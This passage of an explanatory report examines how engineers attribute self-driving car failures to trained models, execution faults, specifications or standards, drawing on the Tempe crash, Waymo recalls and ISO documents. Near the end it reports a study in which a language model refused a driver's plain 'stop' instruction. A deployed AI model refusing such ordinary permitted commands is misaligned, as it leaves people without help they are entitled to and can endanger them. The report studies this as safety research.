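Engineers can run the reference copy many times to measure the normal variation. If its confidence ranges from 0.4478 to 0.4483 and the car recorded 0.4479, nothing suggests an execution fault, and the problem is the model's low confidence about a person in plain view. If the reference copy always gives about 0.93 and the car recorded 0.12, rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

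A tracker's failures are harder to replay because its output depends on earlier images. Replaying only the last image may give a different result even if nothing was broken. Engineers can start the replay several seconds earlier or load the tracker's recorded state. However, an earlier fault may have corrupted that state, in which case the reference copy would repeat the error and the model would wrongly appear to be the cause.

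A failure that does not recur is weak evidence of an execution fault, especially if such faults are rare. Suppose the model causes 9,999 of 10,000 failures and an execution fault causes one. If incomplete recordings prevent 1% of the model's failures from recurring, about 101 failures will not recur, and only one comes from an execution fault. Engineers need supporting evidence, such as a memory error logged at the moment of the failure.

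### Compressed models and mismatched images

Some failures do not fit neatly under either cause, because something changed between training and the road or went wrong during training itself.

| Case | Does the original trained model repeat the error? | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded for the car's chip | No, if rounding alone caused it | The conversion, or training that allows for rounding |
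| Different image-scaling routine | No, if the image is scaled as in training | The car's pre-processing |
| Bug in the training code | Yes | The code, followed by retraining |
| Wrong labels | Yes | The labels, followed by retraining |
| Proof that ignores rounding | Possibly, depending on how the reference copy rounds | The proof |

Developers often compress a model so that it fits a car's small computer. They might replace each 32-bit weight with an 8-bit number, which has only 256 possible values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change each weight by up to 0.004. In *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2018) found that the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.4% to 74.9%, although they had trained it to tolerate the rounding.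 On a test set of 50,000 images, that is a net loss of 750 correct answers. The number of changed answers could be higher, because rounding can also correct mistakes.

If *g* is the compressed model, engineers have three comparisons to make:

- *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* means that the model was inaccurate before compression.
- *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) means that compression changed the answer.
- *r* ≠ *g*(*x*) means that the car did not run the compressed model correctly.

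Developers should keep the original model as well as the converted model, *g*, because investigators who compare the running system only with *g* cannot detect errors introduced by the conversion. If the developers intended the rounding and tested *g* before release, it makes sense to treat *g* as the trained model and the accuracy lost to rounding as a model insufficiency. If a bug in the conversion tool corrupted a layer, the cause is a software defect.

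Image scaling can cause a similar mismatch. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 0, 0, 200 and 200, because a distant pedestrian's leg covers the last two. The routine used in training shrinks the image by averaging each group of four, which gives 100. The car's routine keeps only the first pixel of each group, which gives 0, so the leg disappears from the image.

The replay test gives two answers here, depending on which image engineers use. If they replay the image that the network received, the network misses the pedestrian again and the model looks inaccurate. If they start from the camera image and apply the pre-processing routine used in training, the network finds the pedestrian. For the ML system as a whole, the cause is a defect in the pre-processing software. But a network that fails whenever the scaling changes slightly also lacks robustness, and developers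 may want to correct both the software and the network.

### Errors that enter during training

A bug in the training code can affect the weights the network learns. Developers often mirror some training images so that the network sees more variety. If the code mirrors an image but not its labelled box, a pedestrian who now appears near the right edge still has a box near the left edge, and the network is trained on an empty patch of road labelled as a pedestrian. The car later runs this network correctly, so engineers using the replay test will trace the failure to the model.

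The origin is still an ordinary programming mistake, whether or not it counts as a fault by definition, and a code review or a simple unit test could have caught it. To confirm that the mistake caused the missed pedestrian, engineers can correct the code and retrain. One retrained network that finds the pedestrian is not enough, because training usually starts from random weights and two networks trained on the same data can differ on a difficult image. Engineers can get better evidence by training several networks with the bug and several without it, then comparing how often each group fails.

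A hardware fault during training can also corrupt the weights. If the developers release the corrupted weights, every car may run them correctly and still behave wrongly. The replay test shows whether the car computed the released function, but not what made that function wrong.

Wrong labels also complicate the test, because they can lead engineers to judge the model against a wrong answer. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. A perfect model would score only 97% on a test with 3% wrong labels. After an accident, a person should therefore determine *y* from the scene.

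In training, the pattern of wrong labels matters as much as their number. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but if the people who label the images regularly overlook pedestrians in glare, the network learns to miss them too. Its misses will then count as correct on a test set labelled by the same people.

### A proof that holds only in exact arithmetic

Some verification tools treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers and ignore rounding. Such a tool might prove that, for every small change to an image, the "pedestrian" score exceeds the "background" score by at least 0.000001. If rounding on a car's computer can shift each score by 0.000002, the computed score for "background" can still be higher.

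Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this can happen in practice. They searched for and found inputs that violated a verifier's robustness claims about a trained network.

If *f* is the exact formula, then *r* ≠ *f*(*x*) in such a case, even though no component is defective and the processor rounds as its designers intended. A replay on similar hardware may repeat the error, while a calculation with more digits gives the proven answer. Engineers can avoid the problem by defining *f* as the program with its rounding included, or by requiring a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error.

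### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

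Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each switch, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It usually predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.

The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

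The braking design affected the speed of the impact. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19 metres per second (68 km/h). Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the most the system allowed, would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h, by a rough calculation. But the design also allowed braking to increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach. Because the system could not prevent the collision within these limits, it was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gradually.

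The record points to several causes at once:

- **Trained model.** The unstable classifications look like model errors, but the NTSB does not say in its description of object classification which parts Uber had trained.
- **Hand-written logic.** Ignoring the earlier positions after each reclassification was a design rule, and most likely one that programmers wrote.
- **Specification.** The design did not consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls such a difference between intended and specified behaviour a semantic gap. Holding back the brakes was also a deliberate design choice.
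- **Execution fault.** The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The specification and the classifications are hard to separate. The NTSB says the system failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because it had no provision for jaywalking. But it also says the system could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. More stable classification might therefore have partly made up for the missing provision.

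The lack of reported failures does not rule out silent data corruption, which triggers no report. But the recorded behaviour matches the system's design so closely that no execution fault is needed to explain it.

Investigators used something close to a replay test. Uber played back the recorded sensor and vehicle data at their request, and the investigators used it to build a timeline. Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the collision. This simulation tested the remedy, whereas to check for an execution fault, engineers would have to rerun the original version and see whether it repeated its outputs. The new version also differed from the original in several ways, so the simulation does not show which change prevented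 the collision.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. Uber's poor safety procedures contributed. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

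### What robotaxi recall filings reveal

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several recalls with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The public descriptions seldom make clear whether a trained model was responsible.

| Recall | What the record points to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024, towed vehicles | Wrong predictions of their movement | Whether a trained model made the predictions |
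| June 2024, utility poles | Perception and an incomplete map | Whether the perception score was learned |
| May 2025, chains and gates | Detection or the response to it | Which of the two |
| December 2025, school buses | A new prediction method combined with a yielding feature | Which parts were trained |
| May 2026, flooded roads | The choice to slow down instead of stopping | Whether the specification, a rule or a trained model led to it |
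| June 2026, construction zones | Wrong priorities, poor recognition or both | How much each contributed |
| November 2026, closed freeway lanes | No particular component | The cause and the final remedy |
| November 2026, officers directing traffic | The response to an obstructed officer | Whether memory, a rule or a trained model failed |

For the towed vehicles, *Ads software error may cause crash* gives only the inaccurate prediction and the software update. The utility pole recall is better documented. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo described a car that hit a wooden pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Such a collision required four conditions together: the pole stood within the road with no hard edge around it on the map, the perception system gave it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby made the car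 keep away. Waymo changed both the software and the map. The missing edge was an error in the map data, so a perfectly accurate perception network would not have fixed the whole problem.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed collisions with chains and gates to how the system detected the object or how it responded, without separating the two. NHTSA and Waymo had identified 16 such collisions. The new software "significantly reduced" their likelihood. One would expect a partial improvement like this from a better model, though better rules could also produce it.

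The flood recall provides more information about perception. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an empty car detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. The car had detected the water, so the shortcoming was in how it responded. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to narrow the conditions in which its cars may drive. This reduces the risk whichever component made the decision.

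The construction-zone filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), helps to rule out independent hardware faults. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between cones. Such faults are very unlikely to have affected seven computers in the same way on the same day. The cause could still be a bug in the software that runs the models, because every car would share that too.

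Waymo blamed wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone, and its software update addressed both possible causes. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo stopped driving on freeways while it worked on a remedy.

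The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. If the car could no longer detect the officer, its reaction would have depended on the data it had stored about the earlier signals, so engineers could not reproduce that reaction from a single image.

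Some collisions may involve no failure of either kind. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. If the child appeared too late for any car to stop, investigators would have to ask whether the car's specification should have required a lower speed.

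### How US recall law treats the different causes

US law does not classify safety defects by whether a model, a program or a chip caused them. The 1966 National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which the NTSB quotes, aims to protect the public from unreasonable risk arising from the "design, construction or performance" of vehicles. The current statute's definition of a defect includes defects in performance, construction, a component or material. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and remedy it.

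The government does not have to prove the technical cause either. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in ordinary use can establish a defect without any finding about why the part failed. By that reasoning, a record of missed pedestrians could establish a defect even if nobody could explain why the network missed them.

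NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause. Waymo left it blank or marked it "not reported" in all five filings described here, and the recalls went ahead. For the construction zones, NHTSA listed the component as self-driving software, a category that does not separate trained models from other code. NHTSA did object to a missing remedy after the flood recall, and told Waymo to submit an amended report describing one.

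A defect can lead to a recall before it injures anyone, and a company must still fix it even if its overall record is good. Rivers notes Waymo's statement that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo had also compared its cars with human drivers before it recalled 3,067 vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, which had caused no collisions.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars stopped for school buses but sometimes drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. A feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses had existed for some time, but it did not cause this problem until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly classified the cars as being in the bus's way. Waymo kept the feature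 but stopped it from overriding the duty to wait, and all affected cars had the update by 17 November.

This cause is well documented because engineers could compare versions with and without the behaviour. But it was not the whole explanation, since most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update. In November 2026, the agency opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The NTSB is also investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, and has not yet determined their probable cause.

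## Does a badly trained model count as faulty, and which standard then applies?

A network trained on too few images taken in low sun is faulty in the general vocabulary of dependable computing. The automotive standards call the same weakness a functional insufficiency and cover it in a separate document. Whether the newer label describes anything new affects which methods a manufacturer has to use and whether engineers may give the model's errors a probability.

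### Poor training data as a development fault

Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development and use. People, tools and production facilities can all introduce faults during development, either by doing something wrong or by failing to do something. Developers who never collected images of pedestrians in low sun have therefore introduced a fault by omission.

The taxonomy also classifies the omission by the reason for it. It was a mistake if nobody thought of low sun, but a deliberate, non-malicious fault if a manager cancelled the evening drives to save money. People often recognise such deliberate faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

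The main SOTIF terms have close counterparts in this older vocabulary.

| SOTIF term | Counterpart in the taxonomy | In the low-sun accident |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Development fault | The network relies on contrast that glare removes |
| Insufficiency of specification | Specification fault | Nobody listed low sun as a condition |
| Triggering condition | Activation pattern, the input that activates a dormant fault | A pedestrian with the sun behind them |
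| Output insufficiency | Failure of a component | The network outputs no box |

In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues complained of the "continuing and unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts" for familiar threats. A critic could make the same complaint about SOTIF, which came later.

The objection also affects which standard applies. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) quotes the definition of a systematic fault in IEC 61508, the general standard behind ISO 26262. Such a fault has a deterministic link to a cause, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. Retraining a network on better data changes its design, so the low-sun weakness fits the definition. The survey compares biased datasets to classical software bugs because both result from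 an imperfect design process. It adds that functional safety standards do not explicitly characterise the failures of learned systems.

ISO 26262 already covers systematic faults. If a weakness that a model learns in training is one of them, it would seem that ISO 26262 applies and a separate standard is unnecessary.

The older vocabulary also leads to sound engineering advice. Avižienis and colleagues call for redundant channels with separate designs to protect against a design fault that reliably recurs under the same conditions. The same remedy applies when two copies of a network fail to detect the same pedestrian.

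### Sorting causes by the methods they need

Supporters of SOTIF can accept all of this. Burton based the causal model for machine learning on the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues. The case for SOTIF is that engineers sort causes to choose methods, and that a code review and a search for triggering conditions find different problems.

This reply works well for the low-sun accident. Engineers can apply or adapt many of the software methods in ISO 26262 to a neural network. However, a review of the code that runs the network would not reveal the missing evening images, while a systematic search through driving conditions might.

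Sorting problems by method works less well when a cause and its effect need different methods. For example, if a bug mirrors the training images but not their labels, the cause is an ordinary coding mistake, but the effect is a weakness in the weights, which developers can find by testing the trained model. The cause then falls under ISO 26262 and the effect under ISO 21448.

The scopes of the two standards also refer to causes rather than methods. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses root cause to classify faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings. It places hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262, and environmental effects such as stray radar reflections under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both standards. A sensor that has drifted out of calibration with age may fall under either, depending on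 the safety analysis.

The reply therefore justifies two sets of methods, but it gives no rule for assigning every defect to exactly one standard. A team that uses a defect's label to decide which analysis to skip may miss the defect's cause or its effect.

Whether a badly trained model is called faulty should not change how much risk is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 adopts the definitions of risk and safety in ISO 26262 and adds two kinds of cause, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. But the label can change how much work a team does. In the example of the hands-free motorway feature, the hazard received only a QM grade under ISO 26262, while the assessment under ISO 21448 required further evaluation.

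### Can a deterministic model have a failure probability?

ISO 26262 sets numerical failure targets only for random hardware failures, so if a model's errors are systematic, it is unclear whether engineers may assign them a probability. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets functional safety standards as ruling out any design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. On that reading, a pedestrian detector with a known miss rate could not comply, however low the rate.

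Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, accepts that a model with frozen weights is deterministic. If it receives exactly the same input twice, it gives the same answer twice, right or wrong. The probability comes from the inputs:

*P*(failure) = sum of *P*(*x*) over all inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*

Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in ordinary light but misses every one in low sun, which occurs in 0.1% of encounters. Its failure probability is 0.1%, although nothing about the detector is random. In a region where low sun occurs in 0.3% of encounters, the same detector's failure probability is 0.3%. The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and where it operates.

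The same reasoning applies to conventional software. A program that crashes only on 29 February fails on one day in 1,461, so its failure probability on a randomly chosen day is about 0.07%. Pai explains that guidelines for aircraft software avoid such figures and rely on a rigorous process for finding and correcting development errors. Once somebody finds the date bug, a programmer can remove it. Developers of a large network cannot correct its errors one by one, and they expect some to remain, so they have more need of a failure probability.

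Other researchers describe learning itself as random. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", in contrast to classical algorithms. They list three sources of error:

- The family of functions the developers chose may not contain the correct one.
- The training set is only a sample of the possible inputs.
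- The training algorithm may stop before it reaches the best available solution.

This is consistent with Pai. Chance affects which function training produces, since a different sample of images would have produced different weights. Once the developers freeze the weights, the function is fixed.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving the learned component part of the system's budget for dangerous failures. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the computer running the model can also fail, and that engineers have to account for this separately. The two probabilities combine simply. The delivered result *r* can differ from the correct answer *y* only if the model is wrong, the run is faulty, or both:

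*P*(*r* ≠ *y*) ≤ *P*(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + *P*(*r* ≠ *f*(*x*))

If the system is allowed to fail in one encounter in a million, and execution faults cause at most one failure in 10 million encounters, the model can be allowed to fail in up to nine encounters in 10 million.

Pai works with such a budget for an aircraft system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. An earlier safety assessment classed the loss of this warning as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once in 1,000 flight hours. The assessment allotted missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 signs, because an aircraft is assumed to encounter two signs per flight on average.

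The system must detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network examines 12 images in that time, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of them. The budget therefore applies to the confirmed result, and engineers have to derive a separate limit for missing the sign in a single image.

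*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* warns that engineers interpreting a failure probability have to weight errors by importance, not simply count them. A low overall probability also does not excuse leaving a known weakness in place.

### Why critics considered the older standards incomplete

Even after developers decide which standard applies, they still need a way to make a learned component safe. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) concluded that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO/PAS 21448, the preliminary SOTIF standard, offered a solution. ISO 26262 did not cover requirements for datasets, suitable performance metrics or the difficulty of interpreting a model. The researchers cited earlier work that identified 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision algorithms. Developers would have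 to cover these hazards in their test data and design protection against them.

Radlak and colleagues nevertheless wanted to extend ISO 26262 instead of writing a new standard. They proposed adding the missing material to documents that ISO 26262 already requires, beginning with the definition of the vehicle function. The industry had used ISO 26262 since 2011, and learned components share hardware and interfaces with conventional software that must comply with it. A separate standard would take a lot of work and might duplicate or contradict existing rules. Their proposal specifies where developers should record the evidence but excludes pass/fail criteria.

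*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* takes the opposite view, that machine learning cannot directly meet the requirements of functional safety standards and needs new safety concepts. Retraining a network is one difficulty, because developers cannot analyse its effects in as much detail as those of a change to conventional code, where they can often trace which functions the change affects.

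The two papers also describe IEC 61508 differently. According to Radlak and colleagues, the standard explicitly recommends against artificial intelligence algorithms. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* cites a table in the 2010 edition, which advises against using AI for fault correction, and gives dynamic reconfiguration as the reason. A pedestrian detector with frozen weights does not reconfigure itself while the car is driving, so that reason would not apply to it.

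### How ISO/PAS 8800 covers both causes

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, brings both causes into one document. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO lists three sources of dangerous behaviour that the document addresses:

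- **Output insufficiencies,** such as a missing box around a pedestrian in low sun.
- **Systematic errors,** such as those caused by a bug in the software that runs the network.
- **Random hardware errors,** such as a flipped bit in the network's weights.

For malfunctions of an AI system, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts clauses from ISO 26262 and includes an annex on where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. For functional insufficiencies, it extends the concepts of ISO 21448 with a causal model of how they arise. Developers use this causal model to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce the risk.

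Under ISO/PAS 8800, a manufacturer does not have to decide whether poor training data are a "fault" before choosing which document to apply. The distinction still matters within the document, because the two kinds of cause lead to different requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers confidence in the software frameworks and tools used to develop models, which helps with the mirrored-image bug because that bug starts in the training software and ends up in the weights.

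The wording of the scope has changed since the early drafts. In March 2023, *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) summarised the planned scope as "functional insufficiencies, classic systematic faults and random hardware faults". The published version refers to output insufficiencies and errors. These terms describe wrong results and internal states more than their causes, so the scope is easier to apply when the cause is still unknown.

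ISO/PAS 8800 also covers systems that ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, does not. ISO 21448 concerns functions that need a proper awareness of the surroundings, derived from sensors and processing algorithms. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. This limits Burton and Herd's claim that SOTIF suits hazards from inaccurate models, because a badly trained engine controller can have an inaccurate model and be outside the scope of ISO 21448. The SOTIF concepts may still suit the controller, but they apply to it through ISO/PAS 8800.

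*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how the division works for a model that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. The case study uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, because the system has no complex sensors. The model and the AI system as a whole fall under ISO/PAS 8800. If conventional software prepares the model's input, engineers assess that software under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system.

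AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that ISO considered it impossible for ISO/PAS 8800 to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to construct an assurance argument for each project. The document also leaves out hazard and risk analysis, which engineers carry out for the whole vehicle under other standards.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to translate the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that those two standards do not make this possible for Level 3 cars. If so, developers can follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still not know how accurate their model has to be.

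### Two other ways to avoid the dispute

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety in any industry, classifies AI technologies by how well existing safety standards apply to them and by the complexity of the problem. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, and ISO notes that in a car this means ISO 26262 alone. A small learned function that engineers can specify and check completely might qualify for Class I, but a pedestrian detector would not, because it has no complete specification.

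UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products published in April 2020, provides a basis for checking whether the developers' safety case is complete. Radlak and colleagues describe it in a later version of their paper. It lists topics that a safety case must address, but doesn't recommend a technology or set pass/fail criteria. It emphasises conformity with ISO 26262 but relates its content to only a few of that standard's clauses.

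| Document | How it approaches a badly trained model | What it leaves to developers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Treats wrong outputs as insufficiencies, alongside malfunctions | The assurance argument and the targets |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Asks whether existing standards are sufficient for the technology | The details for each industry |
| UL 4600 | Expects the safety case to deal with it | The methods and the level of performance |

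ISO/PAS 8800 adapts TR 5469's general framework to road vehicles but does not use its classes by name. Car developers can therefore use TR 5469 to decide whether ISO 26262 is enough and, if it is not, apply ISO/PAS 8800.

### Language models that control a car

Large language models make the cause of a failure harder to assign, because the carmaker often did not train them. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (June 2026) examined systems that turn a driver's spoken instructions into driving commands. They concluded that the solutions available under ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for these systems.

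The researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program. A speech recogniser transcribes the driver's speech, a language model interprets it, and the program runs a command that would control the vehicle. The researchers spoke 30 instructions into a laptop with each of four language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5.

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help, while the other three models selected the stop command. In another test, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. The speech recogniser produced no text, but Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a lane change to the left.

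The responses were also slow. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 1.8 seconds on average to turn speech into a command, GPT-5.2 took 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers between 25 and 51 metres in those times. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds, in which the car would travel almost 1.5 kilometres.

The models chose the same command as a simple keyword program in 57% to 70% of cases. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the keyword program can be wrong. For "Please speed up", it chose a lane change to the left, and so did all four models. Feakins and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare the models' consistency. They present the experiment as proof that these failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. Newer models may respond faster or refuse less often, so the results are better evidence about gaps in the guidance than about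 current models.

In their safety argument, the researchers trace one hazard, delayed steering, to two causes. They deal with slow responses under ISO 21448. They deal with value misalignment, in which a model does not act as people intend, under ISO/PAS 8800. That document suggests several remedies, but a carmaker that buys a closed model can use only some of them:

- **Reward modelling** means training the model further on human judgements of its answers. It takes considerable resources, and usually the company that built the model does it.
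- **Value specification** can mean giving the model written instructions on how to behave. Nobody knows how well this works in a safety-critical system until someone tests it there.
- **Adversarial testing** is open to the carmaker, which can search for harmful behaviour in its own vehicle. It can reveal a refusal to stop but does not correct it.

Feakins and colleagues also did not complete the part of their argument about a run-time safety monitor, because it is unclear how such a monitor would work.

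The refusal to stop is hard to classify by cause. The computer may have run the model correctly, and the refusal may have come from training meant to prevent harm in a chatbot. The carmaker cannot check this because it has no access to the training data. Avižienis and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, warning that off-the-shelf components may contain unknown development faults and have incomplete or incorrect specifications. On their account, the failure could be due to the model's training, the carmaker's decision to use it in a car, or both.

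SESEC's *New National Guidelines Set Framework for Automotive AI and Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that a Chinese standards committee approved technical guidelines on 22 July 2026 for assessing the capabilities of language models in cars. However, a capable model can still be too slow or refuse an instruction.

### The state of the standards in late 2026

ISO/PAS 8800 remains available, but ISO's catalogue marks it for revision. According to ISO data in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, ISO made this decision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects for a revised specification. ISO is now developing a full International Standard in several parts. It received the proposal for the first part on 3 March 2026 and registered it as a project on 7 October.

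ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary and basic concepts. Part 2 (2026) will set general requirements that do not depend on a particular AI technology, and later parts can add requirements for specific methods, such as machine learning. The scope of the new series mentions only "AI errors" and no longer lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately. Depending on how Part 1 defines an AI error, the dispute over the word "fault" could become less important or move to a new term.

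The third edition of ISO 26262 is also at an early stage. ISO's page for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* lists a second working draft whose comment period has closed, and ISO data show Part 1 at the same stage. The draft scope of Part 7 still excludes nominal performance, so the new edition would not cover the accuracy of trained models. The draft scope also adds a note that other application-specific safety standards can complement ISO 26262.

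UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would appear no earlier than 2027 and would include updates for artificial intelligence. Publication in 2027 now looks optimistic, because the drafts still need more rounds of comments and voting.

The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, is also under revision. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2025), a project page from the German standards institute, lists 14 October 2025 as the start of work on a new edition. Work on two technical reports on AI began on 2 June 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) concerns worked applications of the current specification, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) concerns measurement. These reports could help address the criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 contains too little detail, although technical reports do not set requirements.

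China announced a further project on 8 September 2026. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CRI, describes it as the first international standard on automotive AI safety to be developed under China's leadership. The national standards administration has approved the project, which experts from China and the United States lead jointly. Specialists from countries including Germany, France and Japan are taking part.

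According to Li Bo of the Chinese research institute for automotive standards, the standard would also address risks from both system failures and inadequate AI performance. It is meant to replace general principles with measurable limits. Li gave at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours as a key figure for automated driving, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems. At that rate, 10,000 cars driving at the same time would have about one incident per hour in total. The figure is 10,000 times the ASIL D limit for random hardware failures, but the two are comparable only if an "incident" means an equally serious event, and the announcement does not define the word.

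The announcement does not mention ISO or give a project number, so it is unclear how the project relates to the new ISO series. The technical report on methods and metrics covers a similar subject, but a technical report could not impose the binding limits that Li described.
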